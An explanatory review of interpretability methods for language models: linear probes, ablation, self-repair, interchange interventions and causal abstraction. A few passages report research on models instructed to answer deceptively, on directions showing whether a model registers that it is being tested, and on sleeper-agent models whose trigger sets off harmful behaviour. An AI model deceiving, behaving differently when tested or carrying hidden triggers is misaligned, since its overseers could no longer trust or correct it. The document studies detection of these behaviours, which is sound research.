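The first constraint suits a downstream system that is linear, and Harding cites evidence that even highly nonlinear systems may decode information linearly. The structure of a language model gives this some support, because a neuron in an MLP starts with a weighted sum, just as a linear probe does. If a linear probe can separate singular from plural subjects, a neuron in the next layer could do so too. But a probe with a thousand hidden units may do in one step what would take the network several layers. Harding regards both constraints as provisional, and other networks may need different ones.

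On this view, control tasks rule out probes that memorise as stand-ins for the later layers, assuming that those layers don't decode the activations by memorisation. Control tasks are also compatible with using probes to find where in a network the information is easiest to extract. A researcher might use a very small linear probe to choose a layer while believing that the later layers decode it nonlinearly. The probe could then locate the information without being a good model of how the network uses it.

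No single probe is likely to match the downstream system exactly. Harding recommends training several successful probes and treating them as a sample of the possible ways to decode the property. One reason is that a network may store the same information in several places, and a probe can succeed by using only one of them. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues set randomly chosen neurons to zero at each step of a probe's training, so that the probe could not depend on a single copy.

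### What the probe reads and what the model uses

A small linear probe shows that later layers *could* decode the subject's number, but not that they do. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this difference with a probe for truth. They showed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and other topics, and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. Their probe was a single direction in layer 20 that separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

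To see what this direction was made of, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of features drawn from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction lined up with the probe's, and again by how much a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top hundred features in the two rankings had only twelve in common, although chance would have given fewer than one.

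They then subtracted selected features from the activations and let the model finish its computation. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it. The probe's output, by contrast, shifted about five times as much when they removed the probe-only features as when they removed the shared ones.

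The probe had still found something the model uses, since removing the probe's entire direction changed 18% of the answers. Tiwari and colleagues also selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's output, which depends on how active a feature is as well as on its direction, and removing those changed nearly as many. Removing the features that ranked highest for the model's sensitivity alone changed only 5%. The mistake is to assume from a probe's weights that the features best aligned with it are the ones that affect the model's answers.

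The contrast was also weaker when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features changed 12% of the answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Almost all the changes in a sample of 800 statements were from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The shared features therefore pushed the model towards saying "True", and removing them did not make it honest. The study covers one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder, always with an instruction to deceive. Extending it to a probe for cheating in computer code failed because the autoencoder preserved only 26% of that probe's signal.

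Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found mismatches in both directions. They studied whether training models on images as well as text affects how the models reason about space from text alone. For each model, they took the difference between its average representations of text and of images, and removed the resulting direction while the model worked on text-only tasks. In one spatial task, "navigate", the model reads a description of a walk and must determine whether it ends where it began. A comparison task is to evaluate logical expressions made of "True", "False", "and" and "or".

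They also trained probes to tell, from the activations along that one direction, which of these two tasks the model was doing.

| Model | The probe's accuracy | Effect of removing the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | 100% | Accuracy fell by 27.6 points on "navigate" and rose by 5.6 on logic |
| BAGEL, in the pathway for understanding images | About 73% in the last layers | No selective harm to spatial tasks |
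| Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 8 | 54%, against an average of 83% for random directions | Strong harm to a task about coloured objects, which no random direction matched |

In Chameleon, the direction was readable and the model used it. In BAGEL, the direction was readable, but the model did not seem to rely on it specifically for spatial reasoning. In Qwen, the direction with the strong effect was barely readable.

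The last two rows are less damaging to probes than they look, because the probes and the removals tested different things. The probes had to tell two tasks apart, which is easy when one is full of words like "left" and "forward" and the other of words like "and" and "or". A probe given the whole activation vector scored 100% in every layer of Chameleon. A direction that helps a model reason about space need not separate the tasks. In Qwen, removing the direction hardly affected "navigate", the spatial task the probe was trained on.

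A fairer test would train a probe to predict a spatial fact within a single task. Zhang and colleagues did this with "navigate" questions, replaying the instructions to find where each walk ended. They trained probes on the whole activation vector to predict whether the end was ahead of the start or behind it. In all ten models, the best probes were right 83% to 90% of the time, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 67% of the time. The directions whose removal did the most harm were mostly poor predictors of whether the walk ended ahead or behind.

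In the most striking case, a probe of a model called Emu3 predicted the relative position of the endpoint with 90% accuracy, but Emu3 itself answered only 12% to 18% of the same questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model has the information and fails to use it. That may be so, but the questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Emu3's much lower score suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The probe also did best in Emu3's first layer, before the model could have done much computation, so the probe may have detected which direction words were in the question rather than an endpoint the model had worked out.

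### One concept, many directions

Different ways of training a probe often find different directions, which is evidence against identifying a concept with the direction that a probe finds. Tiwari and colleagues also tried a standard linear classifier as their truth probe and varied a setting that penalises large weights. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the thirty features with the largest weights under the strongest penalty were almost entirely different from those with no penalty.

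*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports a larger problem of this kind. Several groups have looked for a direction that shows whether a model registers that someone is testing it. They subtract the average activations on ordinary prompts from the average on prompts that announce a test. But there are many ways to announce a test. Noël wrote six, along with six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Every pair surrounded the same task text, so only the framing could make the resulting directions differ.

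Agreement between two directions is usually measured by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two directions from the same pair of framings, built from different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees. That is still much closer than chance, since random directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost at right angles. A component common to the 36 directions accounted for only 27% of their variance. Most of the rest was specific to the wording of the test framing or of the ordinary one.

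The wording also changed what a researcher would conclude about models. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated test questions from real user requests. Across four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, the correlation between size and score was +0.94 with one pair of framings and −0.82 with another. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the relationship was positive or negative, and both results fell within the range Noël obtained by changing the framing. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

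A classifier that only counted words, with no access to any model, could separate the test questions from the user requests almost perfectly. Noël then rebuilt the directions from one of the published studies after randomly swapping the labels within each pair of prompts. This removed whatever meaning the directions had, but they still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. A high score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a direction is related to being tested.

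The variance figures come from four small models in one family. When Noël repeated the experiment on two other families, the pattern held but the effect sizes differed. The criticism also concerns the method, and does not settle whether models represent being tested.

But two directions 68 degrees apart can't both *be* the concept of a test. A defender of the identity could say that the concept is whatever the 36 directions share, and that the differences come from the wording. This suggests it would be better to average over many framings, as Noël recommends. However, the shared part depends on which framings the researcher thought to include, and it isn't the direction that any single probe found.

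Grammatical number is probably an easier case, because changing "man" to "men" alters little else in a sentence, whereas announcing a test takes a whole phrase the researcher has to invent. But a direction derived only from sentences like "The man with the children" could partly reflect that construction. Before calling it the direction for singular subjects, a researcher should derive it again from sentences like "The teacher who knows the parents" and check whether the two directions agree.

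Probes can still be useful as alarms. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a certain year in the prompt, sets off harmful behaviour. The researchers built a direction from simple contrasts, such as the answers "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" It separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, although neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in the contrasts. They suggested that the two sets of activations lay so far apart that many directions would separate them. An alarm needs only one such direction, but if many would work equally well, the success of one is no reason to call it the model's concept of danger.

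## What removing activations can show

A probe can show that later layers could decode whether the subject is singular or plural, but testing whether they do requires changing the activations. The simplest change is ablation, which means removing a neuron, a direction or the information it carries, then observing the output. If a network predicts "waves" after "The man with the children" because its activations mark the subject as singular, removing that information should make it predict the correct verb form less reliably. Neurologists reason similarly from brain lesions, though an ablation can be more precise and is easy to undo.

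### Zero, the average, or another input

Removing an activation means replacing it with another number, because a layer always computes some value for each neuron and each direction. Suppose the value along some direction is 3 when the subject is singular and 1 when it is plural. *Zero ablation* sets the value to 0, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over many inputs, and *resample ablation* sets it to its value on another randomly chosen input.

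Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. They pair each input with a partner that differs only in the property of interest, as "The men with the children" differs from "The man with the children". Let *m* be the midpoint between the two values along the direction, and Δ the partner's value minus the original one. Replacing the original value with *v* is then a dose of

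λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

The dose is +1 if the value stays the same and −1 if it becomes the partner's value. A dose of 0 puts the value halfway between the two. For the singular sentence in the example, *m* is 2 and Δ is −2.

| Ablation | New value | Dose | When it removes the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | Only if 0 happens to be the midpoint |
| Mean, half the inputs singular | 2 | 0 | It does here |
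| Mean, 90% of the inputs singular | 2.8 | +0.8 | Only if the inputs are balanced |
| Resample, from a singular input | 3 | +1 | Only on average, over many random inputs |
| Resample, from a plural input | 1 | −1 | Only on average, over many random inputs |

In this example, zero ablation makes the singular subject look more plural than any real plural, while mean ablation over mostly singular sentences barely changes the mark. The two methods could therefore give opposite results on the same network.

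*Projection* removes a direction from the whole activation vector. If *u* is a direction of length 1, the new vector is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

Projection sets the value along *u* to 0 and leaves everything at right angles to *u* unchanged. If 0 isn't neutral, it has the same problem as zero ablation. It also removes only what lies along the chosen directions. If a network marked singular subjects by giving two neurons the same sign, and plural subjects by giving them opposite signs, no single direction would separate singular from plural, so a linear classifier would not find anything to project out.

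### When an ablation counts as evidence of use

Harding sets two conditions that an ablation *a* must meet before its effect can show that a network uses information about a property *Z*. Under the ablation condition,

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) > *H*(*g*(*h*(*s*)))

for every successful probe *g* that is a plausible stand-in for the way the downstream system decodes *Z*. *H* is the uncertainty of the probe's prediction, which is 0.08 bits if the probe gives "singular" 99% and 1 bit if it splits evenly between "singular" and "plural". A single uncertain probe isn't enough, because the downstream system might use a copy of the information that this probe ignores.

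The control condition protects everything else. For every other property *Y*, and every such probe *g*<sub>Y</sub> for it,

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*g*<sub>Y</sub>(*h*(*s*)) ‖ *g*<sub>Y</sub>(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) ≈ 0

so the probe's predictions should barely change. Harding explains the need for this with "The man with the children". Suppose an ablation aimed at number makes BERT give "waves" and "wave" about equal probability, just as a researcher predicted. The same ablation might also have scrambled the information about which words depend on which, so that a probe for sentence structure now outputs nonsense. BERT may still have the number of each noun but no longer have any way to tell which noun is the subject.

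Nobody can train a probe for every other property, so Harding suggests testing the ones that appear in plausible rival explanations. This takes little extra compute because new probes can reuse the saved activations. Keeping the change to the vector as small as possible gives some protection against altering properties that nobody thought to test.

An ablation that meets both conditions must also make the output worse "in an expected way". In an example Harding credits to a referee, a model initially gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If the ablation removes the subject's number, the model should split its probability evenly between "is" and "are". If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its prediction may be worse, but the verb still agrees with the subject, so the change is in tense. The ablation should not change the prediction after "The man with the children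 will", because the verb is "wave" whatever the subject's number. If it does, it has probably violated the control condition.

Removing the number mark should produce an even split between singular and plural verbs only if the network marks both singular and plural subjects. Pythia-70m mainly marks plurals and defaults to singular verbs, so removing the plural mark from "The men with the child" should make it predict "waves" confidently. After "The man with the children", the subject may have no mark to remove, in which case the ablation would do nothing. The expected change therefore depends on a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

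### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested which linguistic properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed each property using iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations, projected out the directions it used, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until the latest classifier scored within one point of always guessing the most common label. They then ran BERT's word-prediction step on the altered activations.

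Any large change to the vectors might harm BERT, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The results below are for BERT's last layer, with every word visible in the input. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Probe's accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
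| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could detect the starts and ends of phrases fairly well, but removing that information did not harm the network's predictions. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a small sample.

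The evidence is strongest for parts of speech, because BERT's errors were the kind one would expect. With the words masked, removing the 12 labels reduced its accuracy on determiners, such as "the" and "a", from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. Knowing the part of speech helps more with determiners because there are only a few of them, compared with thousands of nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

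The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, although removing them did the most damage. It meant removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, which leaves only 30 dimensions, and removing as many random directions did almost as much damage. When the words were masked, both removals reduced accuracy to the same 4.7%.

INLP also leaves nonlinear information in place, and later layers can make it linear again. After Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 part-of-speech labels from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. They therefore describe what they removed as only an approximation of the property.

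### Completeness and selectivity

Later methods aimed to remove a property with less disruption. RLACE, for example, searches for the smallest set of directions whose removal prevents a linear classifier from predicting the property. To compare such methods, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured two quantities that roughly correspond to Harding's conditions. *Completeness* is how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property, and *selectivity* is how little it changes others. (Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity" is a different measure.)

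Canby and colleagues measured both with separate probes, trained on different sentences from the ones used to design the intervention. For a property with *k* possible values, the completeness of a removal is

*c* = 1 − (*k* / (*k* − 1)) × δ(*P*, *U*)

where *P* is the probe's prediction after the removal, *U* gives every value the same probability, and δ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities. With two values, a probe that still gives "singular" 90% yields a completeness of 0.2. Selectivity is 1 minus the shift in a probe's prediction for another property, as a fraction of the largest shift possible.

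They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target was the subject's number (singular or plural), and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys". At its best setting in the last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. RLACE scored 0.30 and 0.78. A completeness of 0.33 means that, on average, the probe still gave a probability of 83% to either singular or plural. The selectivity scores look better, but they cover only one other property.

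A third method, AlterRep, uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the vector towards the opposite grammatical number instead of removing the number. It scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. Canby and colleagues suggest this is because changing a singular subject to a plural one has a counterpart in real sentences, where "boy" becomes "boys". No English sentence has a subject with no number, so the probes had never been given anything like the vectors that removal produces.

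Removal may therefore work better than its scores suggest, since a probe's confidence about such unfamiliar vectors is hard to interpret. But the vectors are also unfamiliar to BERT's own prediction step, which was never trained on subjects without a grammatical number. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports more recent measurements on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70m, but it covers only methods that replace a property's value, so it doesn't settle the question.

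More powerful removal methods could also remove nonlinear information. However, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a more powerful intervention may be more complete but also do more collateral damage, which makes it harder to say why the model's behaviour changed.

### Why no effect does not prove no use

Even a perfect removal can miss something the network uses. Suppose that two units both carry the subject's number as *c*, which is +1 for singular and −1 for plural. The network outputs "waves" if their sum is positive and "wave" if it is negative:

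output = sign(*u*₁ + *u*₂), where *u*₁ = *u*₂ = *c*

In the intact network, the two units sum to 2*c*. Setting either unit to 0 leaves *c*, which has the same sign, so the verb is still correct. Setting both to 0 leaves 0, and the network has no basis for choosing a verb. A researcher who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although the network relies entirely on the two together.

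In this case, the researcher could find the missing evidence by measuring the sum instead of its sign, because each removal halves the sum. That wouldn't work if *u*₂ were a backup that stayed at 0 while *u*₁ was working and became *c* only when *u*₁ failed. Removing *u*₂ from the intact network would then change nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that such a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers study each component only in the intact network. The two can have the same activations, respond the same way to small changes and both have no effect when removed.

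Language models contain arrangements like these. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They measured a layer's importance by its *direct effect*, which is how much its output adds to the score of the model's chosen word, and by how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. The fall was usually smaller than the direct effect, though it should be at least as large because replacing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

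This happened because later layers compensated. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score. This self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

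Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing when they removed single attention heads from models from several families, run on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the prediction improved after a head was removed.

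The best-known backups are in GPT-2 Small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads are responsible for much of this prediction, and "Mary" normally scores 2.57 higher than "John". Removing all three heads changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

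Gong and colleagues turn this into a way of finding backups. They remove a known set of heads *S*, then measure how much more each remaining component *u* matters than before:

score(*u*) = effect of removing *u* after *S* − effect of removing *u* alone

When *S* was the three main heads, a known backup scored higher than another head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact network reached 67%. The result depended on which heads were removed, since sets of three other heads that did similar damage gave only about 40%, which is worse than chance. When the researchers removed the three main heads but kept the likely backups at their normal outputs, the model did much worse, so the repair came from the change in the backups.

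But this method requires the researcher to already know the main heads. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so there are 487,344 possible sets of three, and many more if a set can be larger or include neurons.

### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues dispute that self-repair involves backups switching on. Suppose one component adds 3 to a score and a second, which they call a counterweight, responds to the first by subtracting 1. The score is 2. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3. This would look like partial repair, although nothing has taken over the first component's function.

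To tell the two explanations apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose instead of using a single ablation. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the main signal becomes weak enough, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the signal. Its contribution should then follow a straight line:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. In four models asked to judge statements true or false, 68 of the 81 directions tested had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the main signal. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

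This is good evidence that much of what looks like repair after an ablation reflects opposition that was already there. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something similar on a larger scale. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, even without any ablation. The size of the reversal is roughly proportional to the previous layer's contribution. When they cancelled that contribution entirely, the next layer tended to add some of it back.

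Counterweights and backups may well coexist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports the effects of removing ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia-410M, one after another. Heads that normally suppress copying stopped doing so, as the counterweight explanation predicts, while the net response of the backup heads increased.

The difference between a backup and a counterweight matters when identifying a concept with a set of activations. If a backup can represent the subject's number, the activations that caused the prediction in the intact network are not the only ones that could have represented it. A counterweight only limits how strongly the number affects the prediction, and need not represent the number itself.

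An ablation may also have no effect because it targets the wrong layer. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did little to its predictions, but removing them from some middle layers did more harm in the tests with masked words. BERT may have finished using the boundaries by the last layer, even though a probe could still detect them there.

### Why an effect does not prove representation

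Suppose removing a direction does make "waves" less likely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such a result supports a claim about that edit on the prompts tested. It does not show that the researcher has found the only place where the model does this computation. To conclude that the activations represented the subject's number, the researcher must also rule out less interesting explanations for the change.

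One is general damage, since removing enough of any network will harm its predictions. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed random directions for comparison, and Tiwari and colleagues did the same with random features in their study of truth. The comparison has to match the size of the disturbance as well as the number of components. To do this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in their depth and their effect on the output.

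Ablation also creates activations that never occur in normal use. Language models rescale their activations before computing the final scores, dividing them by a measure of their overall size. Removing a component often makes the total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the words where its direct effect was largest. The amplification occurred on every word with zero ablation, on 99% with mean ablation and on 91% with resample ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation could raise the correct word's score even when the head had been increasing that score.

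Harding worries that such effects will grow as they pass through further layers. She suggests checking what each later layer would predict if it were the last, to see where the change begins. Resample ablation reduces the problem because each replacement is a value the component produces on some real input, though it may not fit with the rest of the vector. Ahmad and colleagues limit their main claims to doses between −1 and +1, which stay within the range of the two real inputs. Mean ablation can produce an abnormal value even when that value looks moderate. For example, if a direction's value is always 1 or 3, a mean of 2 is a value the network never normally encounters.

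An ablation is hardest to interpret when it removes something the concept depends on, rather than the concept itself. To make a verb agree with its subject, a network has to find the subject, and it may need word order to do so. Destroying word-order information would then ruin agreement, even though word order isn't the concept of a singular subject.

Elazar and colleagues tried to detect such cases by attaching the correct label for the removed property to each altered vector and retraining the word-prediction step. With the 12 part-of-speech labels, accuracy recovered from 62% to 97%, higher than it was originally. With grammatical relations it recovered only to 74%, so the removal must have removed other information too. A full recovery is less informative, because the retrained step may have learned to make up for other losses. The labels can also help on their own, since attaching them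 to unaltered vectors improved accuracy by 3 or 4 points.

This control would not work well for the running example. If an ablation had destroyed BERT's ability to find the subject, labelling the subject "singular" would still restore the correct verb, because BERT needs to find the subject only to determine its number, which the label already gives. A better test compares sentences whose subjects are easy and hard to find. "The men" contains only one noun, so a network that can no longer track sentence structure can still choose "wave" after it, but may fail to do so after "The men with the child". If the ablation removes the subject's number itself, the network should do worse on both sentences.

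## What replacing activations can show

An ablation can show that a network uses some information about the subject, but it rarely leads to a precise prediction about the output. Researchers can make such a prediction with an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on one input, the base, and replace part of its activations with the values that part has on another input, the source. The network then finishes its computation. If the replaced part marks the subject's number, a base of "The man with the children" and a source of "The men with the child" should give the plural "wave".

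*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an ablation using a single extra variable, which is 1 if the concept has been removed and 0 otherwise. That variable has no values for "singular" and "plural", so an ablation can test whether a network uses a concept but not how.

A change to "wave" would still be weak evidence that the copied activations carry the subject's number. They might instead carry the choice of verb, since the source sentence already leads to "wave". A better test uses inputs that differ in both tense and the subject's number. "Yesterday, the man with the children" should lead to "was", and "Today, the men with the child" to "are". If activations copied from the second sentence into the first change only the subject's number, the network should predict "were", which neither sentence leads to by itself. If it predicts "are", the copied activations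 carried more than the number.

### The equality task

The standard example is a small task with four objects, which we can write as numbers. The correct answer is True if both pairs are equal or both are unequal:

(*x*₁ = *x*₂) = (*x*₃ = *x*₄)

An obvious algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results. On (2, 2, 5, 5), both checks give True, so the answer is True. On (2, 3, 5, 5), the left check gives False. If we put that result into the computation for (2, 2, 5, 5), the algorithm compares False with True and answers False. A network that works the same way should also answer False on (2, 2, 5, 5) when we replace whichever activations carry the result of the left check with those from (2, 3, 5, 5).

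Other pairs of inputs make for stricter tests.

| Base | Source | Result taken from the source | Algorithm's new answer | Source's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 5, 5), True | (2, 3, 5, 5) | Left pair unequal | False | False |
| (2, 2, 5, 5), True | (2, 3, 5, 6) | Left pair unequal | False | True |
| (2, 2, 5, 6), False | (3, 2, 5, 5) | Right pair equal | True | False |
| (2, 2, 5, 5), True | (7, 7, 5, 6) | Left pair equal | True | False |

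A swap that only copied the source's answer would also pass in the first row, but the other rows rule this out. In the third row, two inputs that each give False combine to give True. In the last row, the answer should stay the same even though the source contains different numbers. If the replaced activations held the first number instead of the result of the check, the network would compare 7 with 2 and should answer False.

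### Causal abstraction

A network can give the right answers without following this algorithm. *Causal abstraction* is the relation that holds when it does follow it, in the sense that interventions on the algorithm match interventions on the network. To state it, we need an alignment map, which assigns a part of the activations to each variable of the algorithm and translates the values of one into values of the other. Let *N* be the network, *A* the algorithm and τ the translation. Then *A* is a causal abstraction of *N* if

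τ(*N* with part *I* set to *i*, on input *x*) = *A* with τ(*I*) set to τ(*i*), on input τ(*x*)

for every input and every intervention that the map covers. In words, we can change the network and then translate the outcome, or translate the change and make it in the algorithm, and we get the same result either way.

Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand for which this holds exactly. In its first hidden layer, four neurons compare the left pair of shapes and four compare the right pair. To translate the values of the first four neurons, they run the network on each input and label the values with the result of the algorithm's left check on the same input. If two inputs produced the same neuron values but different results, the values could not be translated and the abstraction would fail. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 ways to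 take the left result from one source and the right result from another. The network and the algorithm give the same output in every case.

Trained networks seldom match an algorithm so perfectly. Researchers therefore report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. If the base and source are always the same input, this is ordinary accuracy. A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still have low interchange intervention accuracy.

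### Distributed alignment search

The hard part is finding the alignment map. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show with a tiny network why swapping neurons may not work. The network should output True only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute, roughly,

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

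and it outputs True if their sum is more than 1.8. The input (1, 1) gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, which is enough, and no other input reaches the threshold.

On the base input (0, 1), the neurons are at −0.34 and 0.94. We replace the first neuron's value with 0.60, its value on (1, 1). If that neuron carried the first input, the network should now output True, but the neurons sum to only 1.54, so it outputs False. These neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, replace the first coordinate with its value on (1, 1) and rotate back, the neurons take the values 0.60 and 1.28, and the network outputs True. The proposed algorithm was therefore right, and the first test failed because it treated a single neuron as the first input.

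*Distributed alignment search* looks for a suitable rotation automatically. For a base vector *h*<sub>b</sub> and a source vector *h*<sub>s</sub>, the swap is

*h*′ = *h*<sub>b</sub> + *P*(*h*<sub>s</sub> − *h*<sub>b</sub>)

where *P* keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions. The search starts from random directions and adjusts them gradually, so that after each swap the network's output moves closer to the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed. As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method, the rotated vector has one group of coordinates for each variable and a leftover group for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

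In the 2023 study, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the equality task and compared three algorithms. All three give the right answer on every input, so the network's ordinary behaviour was not enough to distinguish them. The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy the search found in each layer. Chance is 0.50.

| What the algorithm stores before its last step | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
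|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is equal | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Whether the left pair is equal | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| The identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

In the first layer, the network carries the results of the two checks, but not the first object, in a form that can be swapped. By the second layer, it has presumably begun to combine the results. For the first algorithm, trying groups of neighbouring neurons gave a best score of 0.60, and replacing the learned directions with the closest set of individual neurons gave 0.73, so a researcher who looked only at neurons would have rejected a correct hypothesis.

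### What a perfect score leaves open

The same study used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". Negation reverses the direction, so "The people are not playing sitars" does not imply that they are not playing instruments. A simple algorithm for this task needs two variables, one for whether there is a negation and one for whether the first word implies the second. The search found an alignment between these variables and the activations in layer 9 with an accuracy of 1.00, though this perfect score turned out to mean less than it seemed.

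Geiger and colleagues then split the directions for the second variable into one part for the identity of the first word and another for the identity of the second, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. The activations were storing "taxi" and "car" rather than the relation between them, which later layers could work out from the two words. When they looked for the identity of the first object inside the network's "left pair equal" directions, accuracy stayed near chance, so in that case the network did store a relation.

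The running example has the same problem. Activations that hold the noun "man" also encode that it is singular, so swapping in those for "men" would make the network predict "wave" whether or not it represents number separately from the noun. To test whether it does, we could take "The men with the child" as the base and "The queen with the children" as the source. The network should predict "waves" in either case, but it should later prefer "himself" if the swap moves only the number and "herself" if it moves the noun.

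A search can also succeed by exploiting accidental mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues ran their search on untrained networks with random weights, which solved the equality task no better than chance. The search failed when the hidden layers were small. When they were far larger than the 16-number input, it found directions that steered the outputs towards the algorithm's answers well above chance, because the layers contained so many random mechanisms that some were useful.

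The published scores for the equality task and for BERT come from the data used in the search. Later work such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) scores the alignment on swaps held out from the search, which guards against directions that fit only particular examples. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adapts the method to the language model Alpaca by learning how many dimensions each variable needs, which researchers previously had to find by trial and error. All these versions restrict the map to rotations. Some restriction is necessary because, under mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match almost any network to any algorithm.

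### Editing an Othello board

Researchers can also replace activations with values they calculate rather than copy from a source input. The best-known example is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which uses the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board.

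The researchers trained a small language model on 20 million lists of random legal moves, such as "E3, D3, C4". The model had 60 tokens, one for each square a player can move to, and received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. In games held out from training, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second model, trained without any game that opened with C5, was wrong only 0.02% of the time.

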